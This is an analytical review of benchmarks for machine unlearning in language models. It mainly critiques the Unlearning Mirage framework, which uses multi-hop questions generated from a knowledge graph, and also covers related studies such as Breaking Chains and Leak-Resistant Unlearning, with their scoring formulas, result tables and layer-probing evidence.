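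The number of hops describes how the program built the question, but the model may not need every hop to answer it. Text about Jack Torrance often mentions King, so a model could have learned to connect the two names directly. A correct answer would still be a leak, but it would not show that the model had joined two facts. DyVal's arithmetic problems avoid this problem because their numbers are random. A test of unlearning can't use random content, because it has to ask about facts the model learned in training.

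For each kind of question, the program randomly samples 100 searches through the graph. With a sample this small, a score of 20 correct answers out of 100 would have a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points, although averaging over several runs reduces it. The researchers also tried a version of the two-hop questions that prompts the model to solve them step by step.

### Aliases in answers and in questions

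An alias is another name for the same person or thing. The framework uses aliases in two ways, which test different things.

An alias in the expected answer changes only the scoring, so the question is no harder for the model. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the question is still "Who wrote The Shining?", but the expected answer is "Stephen Edwin King" instead of "Stephen King". A program that searched the reply for the exact words "Stephen King" would miss the longer name and record a leak as successful forgetting. Accepting both names corrects that error.

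An alias for an intermediate entity (one on the path to the answer) changes the question itself. For example, the two-hop question could call Jack Torrance "John Torrance". If the model fails on one name and succeeds on the other, unlearning has affected a particular wording more than the underlying fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) includes a similar test for model editing. After an edit changes the model's answer about who the musician Prince's siblings are, the model should also give the new answer when a question calls him Prince Roger Nelson.

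Both uses depend on the program matching names correctly. The opposite mistake, treating two things as one because they share a name, is also possible. If the graph stored the novel and the film of *The Shining* as one node, it could list facts about the film as facts about the book, and the program would write questions that mix up the two.

### Questions the model should still answer

To check for unintended damage, Shah and colleagues test facts at two distances from the forgotten ones. If the forgotten fact is that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*, the novel's protagonist is one fact away and the protagonist's occupation is two facts away. They also ask about relations that appear often in the graph, such as "lives in" and "has spouse", for unrelated or distant people and things. A model that has forgotten whom King married should still be able to name other people's spouses.

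The paper's example for this last group is Jack Torrance's wife, Wendy, a character in the same novel. The question therefore tests memory of King's fiction as much as knowledge of marriage in general. A question about George Orwell's wife would have separated the two better.

Deciding which facts should stay the same is easier in model editing than in unlearning. Cohen and colleagues limit their tests to facts within two hops of an edit. If an edit gives Prince an extra sibling, Tyka Nelson should still be his sister and his mother should not change. No comparable rule determines whether a model that forgets King should remember Jack Torrance. A method can therefore lose points on these questions, as on RWKU, for doing what retraining would do.

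The original model's relevance ratings are meant to help draw this boundary. Shah and colleagues write that the model marks the facts that should disappear when it unlearns King, but they only prompt it to rate each triple's relevance to him. Torrance's occupation is relevant to King, but they want the model to keep that fact. They also do not report what rating a triple needs to stay in the graph, so another team could build a different test from the same ratings.

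### The check against the original model

A wrong answer is evidence of forgetting only if the model could answer the question before. The framework therefore tests the unlearned model only on questions that the original model answered correctly. Zhong and colleagues used a weaker filter for their editing benchmark, requiring only that GPT-J recall each fact in a chain separately. Before editing, GPT-J could recall every fact but answered only 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly. If unlearning researchers used this filter, they could mistake a model's difficulty in combining facts for forgetting.

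With the stricter filter, the original model should score 100%. Before unlearning, however, Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.6% on single-hop questions about RWKU's celebrities, 97.2% on two-hop and 84.1% on three-hop. Shah and colleagues do not explain the shortfall. The model may have given different answers on different runs, or the filter may have checked individual facts instead of whole questions.

The reason for a wrong answer matters most on the three-hop questions, because the original model got about one in six of them wrong. An unlearned model's failure on a three-hop question may therefore have nothing to do with unlearning. A leakage rate of 28% on these questions means the unlearned model still answers about a third as many as the original model could.

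The filter does not remove questions that a retrained model could also answer by guessing, such as which language King writes in.

### Combining the answers into one score

Shah and colleagues average the accuracy on one-, two- and three-hop questions to measure leakage, *L*. They call this average the multi-hop forgetting score, which is confusing in two ways, since it includes the single-hop questions and a lower score means more forgetting. Retention, *R*, is the average accuracy on the three kinds of retention question. The overall score is the harmonic mean of 1 − *L* and *R*:

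$$\text{Overall} = \frac{2(1-L)R}{(1-L)+R}.$$

ULD, the method that uses an assistant model to lower the scores of unwanted words, had average leakage of 19.3% and retention of 79.7% on RWKU's celebrities. Its removal score is therefore 80.7%, and its overall score is

$$\frac{2 \times 80.7 \times 79.7}{80.7 + 79.7} = 80.2.$$

A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. Before unlearning, the model had 98.7% retention and 93.3% leakage, which gives a removal score of 6.7%. The harmonic mean of retention and removal is 12.5, while their ordinary average would be 52.7. A model that answered no questions would score zero, because its retention would be zero.

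The formula gives the best removal score for zero leakage and makes no allowance for correct guesses, so a method that refused every question about King could get a better removal score than retraining. The overall score is therefore more useful for ranking methods on the same questions than for deciding whether any of them has matched retraining. It also leaves out general abilities such as arithmetic, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

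### Where the method is hard to apply

The framework works best for famous targets. A model easily produces facts about Stephen King, but Shah and colleagues found it much harder to get consistent answers about specialist subjects such as the hazardous biology and cybersecurity in WMDP. They describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because leftover knowledge can only be found if the model can be made to produce it, and some knowledge is hard to elicit even before unlearning. If the original model produces a fact only in response to an indirect question, the fact may never enter the graph, and the test will not cover it. WMDP's expert-written questions do not depend on a model's output in this way, though they may also miss things.

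Multi-hop questions about private individuals are also likely to be difficult to write, because a smaller graph offers fewer chains to build them from. On average, a graph needed 143 nodes to reach its greatest overlap with RWKU's questions about a celebrity, but only 36 for one of TOFU's invented authors, about whom the model was trained on very little text. Most people who ask a company to remove their data are probably more like the invented authors than like King.

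The framework is also harder to apply when the material to forget overlaps with the material to keep. In one MUSE test, a model must forget the Harry Potter books but remember fan pages about them, which share most of the books' characters and events. To adapt the framework, the researchers chose entities from MUSE's own test questions that appeared on the forget side but not on the retain side, added the ten entities mentioned most often in the books, and built one graph from all of them. This required some of the manual work that the framework was meant to avoid. The researchers consider the framework unsuitable for MUSE's news test, where the model should forget the articles' wording but may remember the news they reported.

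The graph can also vary between runs because the original model can give different answers to the same prompts, so two teams that test the same method on the same person could get different scores. Shah and colleagues do not report how much the results change when the program rebuilds a graph. Teams could publish their graphs with their scores, or build several graphs for each target and report the spread of scores.

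The graph doesn't change once the program has built it, so the test set is generated but not adaptive. Shah and colleagues suggest adaptive questioning as future work. In the post *Beyond the Unlearning Mirage*, Shah presents the framework as installable software that tries aliases and paraphrases automatically, which would let developers test a model before release.

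## What the Unlearning Mirage framework found

Shah and colleagues tested 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The methods were gradient ascent, NPO and DPO, each run alone, with GDR and with KLR, plus task vectors, ULD and in-context unlearning. Their version of DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. The targets were RWKU's celebrities and TOFU's invented authors. They repeated the RWKU test on two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2.

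The experiment was small. Each score is an average of three runs, and each run unlearned two people, or 1% of the benchmark's 200 targets. The results for each method therefore cover at most six celebrities and six invented authors. By comparison, Jin and colleagues averaged their main RWKU results over 100 celebrities, unlearned one at a time. Shah and colleagues don't report how much their runs differed, so gaps of a few points between methods could be due to chance.

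RWKU supplies no text for the model to retain, so the researchers collected the Wikipedia pages linked from each celebrity's page. With these pages, GDR and KLR may have reinforced some of the facts that the model was supposed to forget. For Stephen King, the linked pages would include the one on *The Shining*, which names him as the author, and the researchers don't describe removing such sentences.

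### Leakage rises with the length of the question

| Llama-3.1-8B, RWKU celebrities (%) | One-hop | Two-hop | Three-hop | Retention | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 | 98.7 | 12.5 |
| In-context unlearning | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.5 | 60.0 | 68.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 53.1 | 62.3 |
| DPO | 22.1 | 30.9 | 34.6 | 55.5 | 62.2 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 | 55.8 | 64.6 |
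| NPO with KLR | 17.8 | 22.3 | 31.4 | 74.8 | 75.5 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 | 82.3 | 67.8 |
| Mean of all 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 68.7 | 70.7 |

On average, the unlearned models answered 20.1% of one-hop questions, 27.0% of two-hop questions and 33.9% of three-hop questions. The score rose with each added hop for all 12 methods. The rise is steeper relative to the original model, which scored lower on longer questions. The unlearned models' scores were about 20% of the original's at one hop, 28% at two and 40% at three.

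The averages for TOFU's invented authors were almost the same (20.6%, 26.8% and 33.7%). Phi-4-mini leaked about three points more than Llama at each length, and Granite leaked about as much as Llama. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a separate benchmark, also reports that multi-hop questions sometimes make forgotten knowledge easier to recover. However, the indirect questions described in the next section did not always produce this pattern.

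The rise may have nothing to do with reasoning. The program samples its questions separately for each length, so the three averages cover different facts. A three-hop chain may end at something only loosely connected to King, which unlearning was less likely to disturb, or at an answer that is easy to guess. Two of the paper's example questions, "Who wrote *The Shining*?" and the one about Jack Torrance's creator, have the same answer. Comparing only such pairs would show whether the wording of a question changes what the model reveals, but Shah and colleagues report only the averages.

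Adding GDR or KLR raised retention by 15 to 21 points and increased average leakage by no more than 2.5 points. Retention was lowest for facts close to the target. The unlearned models answered 61.7% of questions about facts one step from the target, 67.7% at two steps and 76.5% about general relations. In-context unlearning had the widest gap, with 93.4% on general relations and 34.2% on facts one step away. Its instruction to act as if King were unknown apparently also made the model withhold facts about his books and characters.

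### Aliases and step-by-step prompts

Replacing the intermediate entity with an alias, such as "John Torrance" for "Jack Torrance", raised average two-hop leakage from 27.0% to 29.4%. Leakage rose for all twelve methods, by between 1.2 points (gradient ascent with GDR) and 5.2 points (task vectors), while the original model's score barely moved. The methods were tested on the same targets, however, so a few easy aliases could have raised all the scores together.

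The effect, if real, is small. Jin and colleagues had included aliases among RWKU's adversarial questions, in a category that replaces key terms with synonyms. They did not list that category among the most effective attacks, which were instructions placed before the question, encouraging phrases placed after it, multiple choice, and questions whose answer is the target's name.

Prompting the models to solve two-hop questions step by step changed average leakage by about a tenth of a point, and no method's leakage changed by more than 1.4 points. If a model answered the Torrance question by identifying *The Shining* and then recalling its author, writing out the steps would turn the second step into the direct question, which unlearned models usually failed. Leakage should then have fallen toward the one-hop figure of 20%. It stayed at 27%, which suggests that the models reached many of these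 answers another way, perhaps through a direct association between Torrance and King. This inference is tentative because the one-hop and two-hop questions covered different facts.

### How much of the older benchmarks it covers

To check that the framework wasn't missing established content, Shah and colleagues counted how many RWKU and TOFU questions had an equivalent in it. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to extract the entity and relation from each RWKU and TOFU question. They then looked for the matching triple in the graph and checked that a question based on it had the same answer, though they also accepted some partial matches. By this count, the framework covered about 78% of RWKU's questions and 66% of TOFU's (2,636 of 4,000).

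The Unlearning Mirage describes this coverage as comparable to the existing benchmarks. That is a good result for a test that needs only a name as input, but the test still misses a third of TOFU. TOFU's models learn about the invented authors from those same 4,000 questions and answers, so the list is close to a complete record of what the model was taught. If questioning the model about an author misses a third of that record, the graph for a real person probably has gaps too, and nobody has a complete list to measure them against. The missing 22% of RWKU is probably also mostly facts the model knew, because Jin and colleagues kept only questions that LLaMA3 8B could answer, and that model is a close relative of the one tested here.

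The coverage figure depends on which facts the questions test, regardless of how they are asked. A plain question from the graph can count as a match for an RWKU question in German or one with a role-play instruction, although an unlearned model might answer one and fail the other. Facts that the framework tests but the old lists lack do not raise the figure.

### The order of the methods barely changes

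Shah and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare the framework's ranking of the methods with the rankings from the older metrics. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For removal, it was 0.87 on RWKU and −0.79 on TOFU, where it is negative only because high Forget Quality is good and high leakage is bad. Agreement on retention was weaker, at 0.75 on RWKU and 0.58 on TOFU.

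ULD and in-context unlearning leaked least on RWKU, by both the benchmark's own score and the framework's. The three versions of NPO came next, and task vectors leaked most. The two rankings differed mainly in the middle, where DPO leaked less than gradient ascent with a regularizer by RWKU's score but more by the framework's.

The researchers reasonably treat the agreement as evidence that their scores are valid. But it also means that a developer choosing among these 12 methods would have learned little from the new test. The multi-hop questions added especially little to the ranking, because three-hop scores rank the methods in nearly the same order as one-hop scores, with a correlation of 0.97.

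Rankings like these also depend on how each method was run. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the forget score after NPO was 26.2 when they adjusted all of the model's weights and 69.7 when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead. That 43.5-point gap is almost as large as the 44.7-point gap between the best and worst methods on the same score in Shah and colleagues' experiment. Nine of the 12 methods are versions of just three, so the correlation rests on fewer independent comparisons than it seems to.

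A company that has promised to delete someone's data needs to know how much of it remains, which a ranking doesn't show. The framework would be useful to such a company if it found leaks that the old tests missed.

### Do fixed lists make unlearning look better than it is?

In Shah and colleagues' comparison on RWKU, that benchmark's forget score was above the framework's average for 11 of the 12 methods. Higher scores mean more leakage, so this result suggests the opposite of their claim that existing benchmarks create an illusion of successful unlearning.

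| Method | RWKU forget score | Framework's average leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| In-context unlearning | 16.5 | 20.8 |
| ULD | 23.8 | 19.3 |
| NPO | 29.8 | 23.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.6 | 24.8 |
| Gradient ascent with KLR | 50.6 | 27.2 |
| Task vectors | 61.2 | 42.3 |

In-context unlearning is the only exception. For seven methods, RWKU's score was even higher than the framework's three-hop score. The gap is wider when scores are compared with the original model's. Gradient ascent kept 51% of the original's score on RWKU and 27% in the framework.

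However, the two scales measure different things. RWKU gives credit for each word of the true answer that appears in the reply, so "Stephen Crane" earns half marks when the answer is "Stephen King", while the framework marks whole answers right or wrong. Most of RWKU's questions are also adversarial or fill-in-the-blank, which makes it a much harsher test than a list of plain questions. The scores therefore don't show that RWKU finds 15 points more remaining knowledge than the framework after gradient ascent.

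The comparison shows that RWKU's scores did not make these methods look successful. Even without the generated questions, a forget score of 39.6 or 61.2 was reason to doubt that the model had forgotten. Jin and colleagues had also shown, with a fixed list, that plain questions can be misleading. After they trained LLaMA3 to answer "I do not know the answer", it scored 13.4 on plain questions and 72.7 on sentences with a blank to fill in. That gap is over four times the average gap between one-hop and three-hop questions in the framework.

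The TOFU results better support the claim that apparent unlearning is an illusion. All 11 methods with a Forget Quality score got at least 0.26, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so none was detectably different from a retrained model. The ULD model scored 0.96 but still answered 11.8% of one-hop and 30.2% of three-hop questions about the forgotten authors. The task-vector model scored 0.33 and answered 29.7% and 51.1%. However, each run used only two authors and 40 questions, so Forget Quality had little power to detect a difference.

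The most useful evidence comes from comparing questions within the framework, because they all share one scoring rule. Average leakage was 20% on direct questions and 34% on longer, multi-hop questions. This supports the claim that direct questions understate leakage, but not the broader claim about fixed lists, because a fixed list could include multi-hop questions too.

### From an indirect answer to remaining knowledge

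The paper mainly argues that a model still has the knowledge if it fails a direct question but answers an indirect one. This argument has four premises.

1. Before unlearning, the model could answer the questions.
2. After unlearning, it fails when asked directly for the fact.
3. It still gives the right answer when asked indirectly.
4. A model that had never learned the information would not have given that answer.

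If all four hold, some of the information survived unlearning. The framework's filter gives good evidence that the original model could answer the questions, apart from the unexplained shortfall on three-hop questions. The leakage scores show that unlearned models answer many indirect questions correctly.

The evidence for direct failure is weaker. The model has to fail a direct question about the same fact it recalls when asked indirectly, and separate averages can't show that. A model that answered 20% of direct questions and 27% of two-hop questions might have remembered a few facts well and answered both kinds of question about them. Shah and colleagues describe cases in which the model fails the direct question but answers the indirect one, including the King example, but don't report how common they are.

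The last premise requires a control, but The Unlearning Mirage reports no results for a retrained model. RWKU has no such model, but TOFU does, because its Forget Quality metric requires one. Testing TOFU's retrained model on the generated questions would have shown how much of the 20.6%, 26.8% and 33.7% came from guessing. If the rate of correct guesses also rises with the number of hops, guessing could explain part of the pattern.

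Models can answer some multi-hop questions correctly by guessing. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) describe two ways a model can do this without combining the facts. It may have seen the first and last entities together so often that one brings up the other, or it may pick an answer that is common for that kind of question, such as "United States" when asked for a country. The researchers found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts.

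To avoid shortcuts, Yang and colleagues built questions whose first entity and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They also excluded chains linking a novel, its main character and the character's creator, because the novel and the creator are likely to be directly associated. The Jack Torrance question uses almost the same chain in a different order. On the filtered questions, the best models combined two facts they knew in about 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only about 5% when it was a year. Since models often fail to combine facts, keeping only the questions that the original model answers correctly may favour questions it can answer through a shortcut.

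Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) check for shortcuts in *Hopping Too Late*. When they ask who is married to the performer of the song "Imagine", they also try the prompts "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model answers "Yoko Ono" to either, they drop the question. The same check for King would ask "Who wrote the book?" and "Who wrote Jack Torrance?" If an unlearned model answers "Stephen King" to the first, it is naming a popular author. If it does so only for the second, it has probably linked Torrance directly to King.

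A direct link between Torrance and King would still count as a leak, but a lucky guess about a popular author would not. Shah and colleagues' results make it likely that some information survived, because many of the answers must be quite specific and leakage was high for methods such as task vectors. The results can't show how much survived or whether the model reached it by reasoning through the chain.

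### The Harry Potter test

The old and new scores appear to differ most on MUSE-Books, where a model must forget the Harry Potter novels and remember fan pages about them. Shah and colleagues built the graph from several starting entities and included the step-by-step version of the two-hop questions in the leakage average, so it covers four scores instead of three.

| Llama-3.1-8B, Harry Potter books | MUSE, forgotten material | MUSE, retained material | Framework leakage (%) | Framework retention (%) |
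|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.1 | 62.2 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 19.2 | 73.3 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 13.1 | 69.6 |
| In-context unlearning | 7.9 | 25.3 | 9.6 | 62.4 |
| ULD | 29.4 | 51.4 | 23.4 | 79.9 |
| Task vectors | 42.3 | 57.6 | 23.9 | 80.8 |

The researchers highlight gradient ascent, which looks perfect on MUSE's questions about the books but still leaks information on the framework's questions. Their text gives its minimum multi-hop accuracy as 9.6%, but in their results table its lowest score is 9.2%, on one-hop questions, and its average is 19.2%. The 9.6% is the average for in-context unlearning. The table also gives DPO's average leakage as 17.8%, though its four scores average 12.8%. Neither error changes the general finding, and gradient ascent's 19.2% average supports their point more strongly than the 9.6% in the text.

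A larger problem is that gradient ascent scored zero on MUSE's retained material. A model that can't answer any question about the fan pages has usually stopped producing sensible text. Yet under the framework, the model supposedly answered 73.3% of the retention questions, including 84.3% of those about general relations. Shah and colleagues don't explain how one model could produce both results. The scores might come from different training runs, or different prompts might have had a large effect. Until someone settles this, the contrast between 0 and 19.2% is weak evidence that the generated questions revealed knowledge that MUSE had missed.

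Seven of the 12 methods show the opposite contrast. Their scores on MUSE's questions about the books were higher than their average leakage in the framework, though this again compares word overlap to accuracy. The rankings also barely agree, with a correlation of only about 0.1 across the 12 methods. DPO, for example, did worst on MUSE's questions but had among the lowest leakage in the framework. The framework's leakage scores for this test all fall between 9.6% and 24.2%, so small differences can reorder the methods, but the strong agreement on RWKU and TOFU doesn't extend to every benchmark.

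### The layer explanation

Shah and colleagues suggest that direct and indirect questions depend on different parts of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They hypothesize that the model retrieves the answer to a direct question in its middle layers, which unlearning disrupts, and the final answer to a two-hop question in later layers, which unlearning leaves intact.

The Unlearning Mirage used PatchScopes, a technique for translating a model's internal vectors into words. The tester runs a question through the model, such as one whose answer is Stephen King, and saves the vector from one layer. The tester then gives the model a second prompt, "cat is cat, table is table, blue is blue, X is", and substitutes the saved vector for X. If the model continues with "Stephen King", the vector at that layer already represented King. Repeating this for every layer shows where the answer first appears.

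Stephen King appeared in the middle layers of the original model when the prompt was "The author of *The Shining* is". When the prompt identified the book only by its character Jack Torrance, *The Shining* appeared in layers 1 to 11 and King in layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, the model almost never resolved the direct prompt, but it still resolved both steps of the indirect one.

The researchers call this analysis qualitative and leave a quantitative one to future work. They focus on the King example and don't report how many questions they examined. They chose cases where unlearning worked on the direct question but failed on the indirect one. In such cases, finding the answer inside the model on the indirect question is expected, because the model went on to give it. Shah's later post, *Beyond the Unlearning Mirage*, repeats the explanation without this caution.

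Biran and colleagues, whose method the analysis follows, examined several hundred questions for most of their models after removing those with shortcuts. Their results support the idea of two stages but make the contrast between middle and late layers less clear. When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the intermediate entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the final answer at layer 13.5. The model has 32 layers, so the final answer appeared near the middle, where the unlearning is supposed to have caused damage. They could decode the intermediate entity from the end of its description in only 46% of the correct cases. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, reports that models frequently skip the intermediate step, and that other researchers have used PatchScopes to tell those cases from two-step reasoning. Shah and colleagues could apply the same check to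 their leaks.

In-context unlearning is hard to reconcile with the layer explanation. It changes no weights, so it can't have damaged the middle layers, yet its leakage rose from 14.7% at one hop to 28.5% at three. That 13.8-point rise equals the average for all 12 methods. Leakage rose even more for ULD, which subtracts an assistant model's scores from the output.

A simpler possibility is that unlearning depends on names in the question. A question about Jack Torrance mentions neither King nor *The Shining*, so it may not trigger whatever the model learned, or was told, to suppress. Results from Jin and colleagues, who trained only four adjacent layers of LLaMA3 at a time, are consistent with this. Changing the earliest layers gave the best unlearning without harming neighbouring facts, and one explanation they offer is that this distorts the meaning of keywords related to the target. They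 did not test multi-hop questions, so the idea remains a guess.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could restore the original weights in only the middle layers of a model unlearned by gradient ascent. If damage to those layers is what stops the model from answering direct questions, it should start answering them again, while restoring only the early layers should make little difference.

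## Six logical forms of indirect question

If a model is asked to forget a single fact, such as that Elon Musk runs Tesla, it should also fail to answer "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?", because the question identifies Musk only through that fact. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Breaking Chains*, which they believe was the first study of multi-hop questions in unlearning.

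They started from MQuAKE, the model-editing benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, in which each question joins two to four facts from Wikidata. They discarded the edits and made models unlearn some of the original facts, written as sentences such as "The CEO of Tesla is Elon Musk". Most of the multi-hop questions depended on one forgotten fact. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct. Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO all made the models collapse when used alone, so the informative results come from versions that also trained on retained facts.

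| Before → after unlearning 5% of the facts | Direct questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO: probing accuracy | 99.2 → 66.8 | 98.1 → 90.0 |
| Llama, NPO: word overlap | 58.1 → 51.2 | 29.2 → 29.1 |
| Phi, gradient ascent: probing accuracy | 89.1 → 34.9 | 81.4 → 80.9 |
| Phi, gradient ascent: word overlap | 80.4 → 37.9 | 52.6 → 26.6 |

Probing accuracy is the share of questions where the right answer is the model's top prediction. By this measure, Phi lost more than half of its direct recall but almost none of its multi-hop recall. Choi and colleagues conclude that existing methods can remove single facts but struggle to remove the multi-hop knowledge that depends on them.

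The models' written answers support this conclusion less well. On Phi, word overlap with the right answer fell by about half for both kinds of question. Some of that was general damage, since the score on multi-hop questions about retained facts also fell, from 53.8 to 30.8. Llama's multi-hop overlap barely changed, but it was only 29.2 before unlearning, when probing accuracy was 98.1. Probing accuracy therefore counts as correct many answers that the model would not write.

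A model can also answer some questions correctly without knowing the forgotten fact. One question asks for the continent of the home country of Castres Olympique, a French rugby club. Before unlearning, Llama wrongly placed the club in the United Kingdom but still answered "Europe". A retrained model could make the same mistake and still answer correctly.

As a remedy, Choi and colleagues propose MUNCH, which screens questions as users ask them. GPT-4o splits a multi-hop question into direct ones, and the original model answers each. The system then calculates how improbable those answers are under the unlearned model and replies "I don't know" if any is too improbable. Adding MUNCH to the Llama model unlearned by NPO reduced probing accuracy from 90.0 to 7.4 on forgotten multi-hop questions and from 95.4 to 86.2 on retained ones.

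MUNCH is a filter, and the researchers acknowledge that it leaves the knowledge in the weights. The operator must also keep the original model running and, in the tested version, store a list of the forgotten facts. A company that has promised to delete someone's data could hardly keep that model or that list.

### Five forms besides the chain

Nearly two years later, in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, researchers from Tsinghua University and Ant Group tested six forms of indirect question. The examples below are adapted from their paper, except the Voldemort one.

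| Form | Reasoning | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (hypothetical syllogism) | Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and France is in Europe. | On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? | Europe |
| Rule applied to a case (modus ponens) | Every Quidditch Seeker must catch the Snitch, and Harry Potter is a Seeker. | What is Harry Potter responsible for as a Seeker? | Catching the Snitch |
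| Identity of two names (Leibniz's law) | Tom Riddle attended Hogwarts, and Lord Voldemort is Tom Riddle. | Which school did Lord Voldemort attend? | Hogwarts |
| Intersection (conjunctive composition) | Hedwig is an owl, and Pigwidgeon is an owl. | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? | Both are owls |
| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | The Minister is Fudge or Scrimgeour, and it is not Scrimgeour. | If the Minister is not Scrimgeour, who is it? | Fudge |
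| Negated consequence (modus tollens) | All of Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic, and X does not. | What can we conclude about X? | X is not his student |

Four of the forms come from LogicBench, a test of logical reasoning with nine rules. The researchers added the other two, identity and intersection. They dropped LogicBench's remaining five rules because these either combine simpler ones or only rearrange a statement. They distinguish their benchmark from tests of whether a model can deduce a forgotten fact from the facts it kept.

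### From pairs of facts to questions

The researchers built one set of questions from MQuAKE's Wikidata triples and another from the Harry Potter novels. A language model first extracted relationships, general rules and lists of mutually exclusive options from the novels.

A program then looks for facts it can combine. Chains, rules and negated consequences each need two facts that share a linking entity, such as France in the Louis Joseph example, and differ mainly in how the question uses those facts. Identity needs a fact and another name for its subject. Intersection needs two subjects with the same relation and object, and elimination needs several possible values for one relation.

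GPT-4o turns each match into a question without naming the linking entity. For Louis Joseph, it is instructed to ask about the continent without mentioning France. If the question named France, the model being tested could answer "Europe" from geography alone. GPT-4o writes three versions of each question, and the researchers keep one.

Another language model checks each indirect question by splitting it back into direct ones. The Louis Joseph question should yield "What is the country of citizenship of Louis Joseph?" and "Which continent is France located in?" If the parts don't match the original facts, or if they skip a step, the program discards the question. A further check rejects questions with several valid answers, such as "Name a country associated with this person".

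The MQuAKE set has 500 questions of each form. For the novels, the paper gives 100 per form in one place and 50 in another. Three graduates checked 50 samples of each form, mainly to see whether the questions split correctly, and gave average scores of 98.4 out of 100 for MQuAKE and 99.2 for the novels.

These checks establish that a question matches its facts, but not that a model needs those facts to answer it. One of the published Harry Potter examples asks what Hagrid and the giant share, and the answer, that both are giants, is already in the question. The published example for a negated consequence states both premises, so a model never trained on the novels could work out by logic alone that X is not Dumbledore's student.

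### The relative forgetting score

Since the original models answered direct questions more accurately than multi-hop ones, the researchers measure how much of each model's starting accuracy disappears:

$$\text{Relative forgetting} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}.$$

They call this Forget Quality, but it is unrelated to TOFU's p-value of the same name. The original Llama answered 82.9% of MQuAKE's direct questions. If unlearning cut that to 34.0%, the score would be

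$$1 - \frac{34.0}{82.9} = 0.59,$$

or 59 on the paper's scale of 100. A score of zero means no change, 100 means that the model gets nothing right, and a negative score means that accuracy rose.

If the original model correctly answers 66% of the questions of some form and the guessing floor is 30%, perfect unlearning would score only about 55. The researchers have no retrained model for comparison. They also report starting accuracy only as an average over the six forms (65.8% for Llama, 60.6% for Qwen3-14B and 64.3% for Qwen3-32B), so readers can't convert the score for an individual form back into an accuracy.

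### No form is always the hardest to forget

The researchers tested six methods on these three models: gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors, RMU, prefix-aware localized unlearning (PALU) and attention shifting. PALU makes the model less certain of its next word where a sensitive answer would begin. Attention shifting trains the model to give less weight to important words in the forget set and more to those in the retain set.

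| Relative forgetting, Llama-3.1-8B | Direct | Chain | Rule | Identity | Intersection | Elimination | Negated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 39.8 | 69.4 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | −26.0 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 14.6 |
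| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | 61.5 | 72.5 | 71.0 | −43.9 |
| Mean, six methods on all three models | 44.4 | 42.7 | 35.5 | 47.3 | 53.0 | 38.6 | 33.6 |

The form of the question can greatly change the result. Task vectors score 63.5 on chains but only 27.6 on negated consequences, so a tester who used only chains would have judged the method far more successful than one who used only negated consequences. With 500 questions per form, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

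Chains are not consistently harder to forget than direct questions. Gradient ascent scores 72.0 on direct questions and 82.8 on chains, so the chains lost more of their starting accuracy. Chains have the higher score in eight of the 18 combinations of method and model, including all three models with task vectors and none with PALU or attention shifting. Shah and colleagues found that leakage rose with the number of hops for every method they tested, but that pattern may depend on their questions or on unlearning a whole person.

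The averages are also little evidence that indirect questions leak more in general. The mean score is 44.4 for direct questions and 41.8 across the six indirect forms. Rules, elimination and negated consequences score lower than direct questions, while identity and intersection score higher. The researchers emphasize each method's lowest-scoring form, but the lowest of six scores will usually be below the score for chains.

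Elimination questions most often have the lowest score, in eight of the 18 combinations, counting one tie with direct questions. These include gradient ascent and NPO on both Qwen models. But on Llama, elimination questions lose over 70% of their starting accuracy after PALU, RMU or attention shifting. A tester would have to try several forms, because one method can be weak on a form that another handles well.

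### Scores that reflect more than memory

When applied to Llama, RMU scores only 22.0 on direct questions, so the model still answers most of them. Yet RMU scores over 80 on the identity, intersection and elimination forms. PALU and attention shifting show the same pattern. If a model still answers the direct question, its failure on an indirect one is poor evidence that it has forgotten the fact. It may have lost the ability to handle that kind of question, or may have stopped answering questions worded that way.

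Damaged reasoning could explain PALU's results, because the same Llama model's score on a general reasoning test fell by half. It explains RMU's results less well, because RMU left the reasoning score almost unchanged. Asking the same six forms of question about facts the model should keep would help test this explanation. If accuracy fell just as much on those questions, the fall would have little to do with forgetting.

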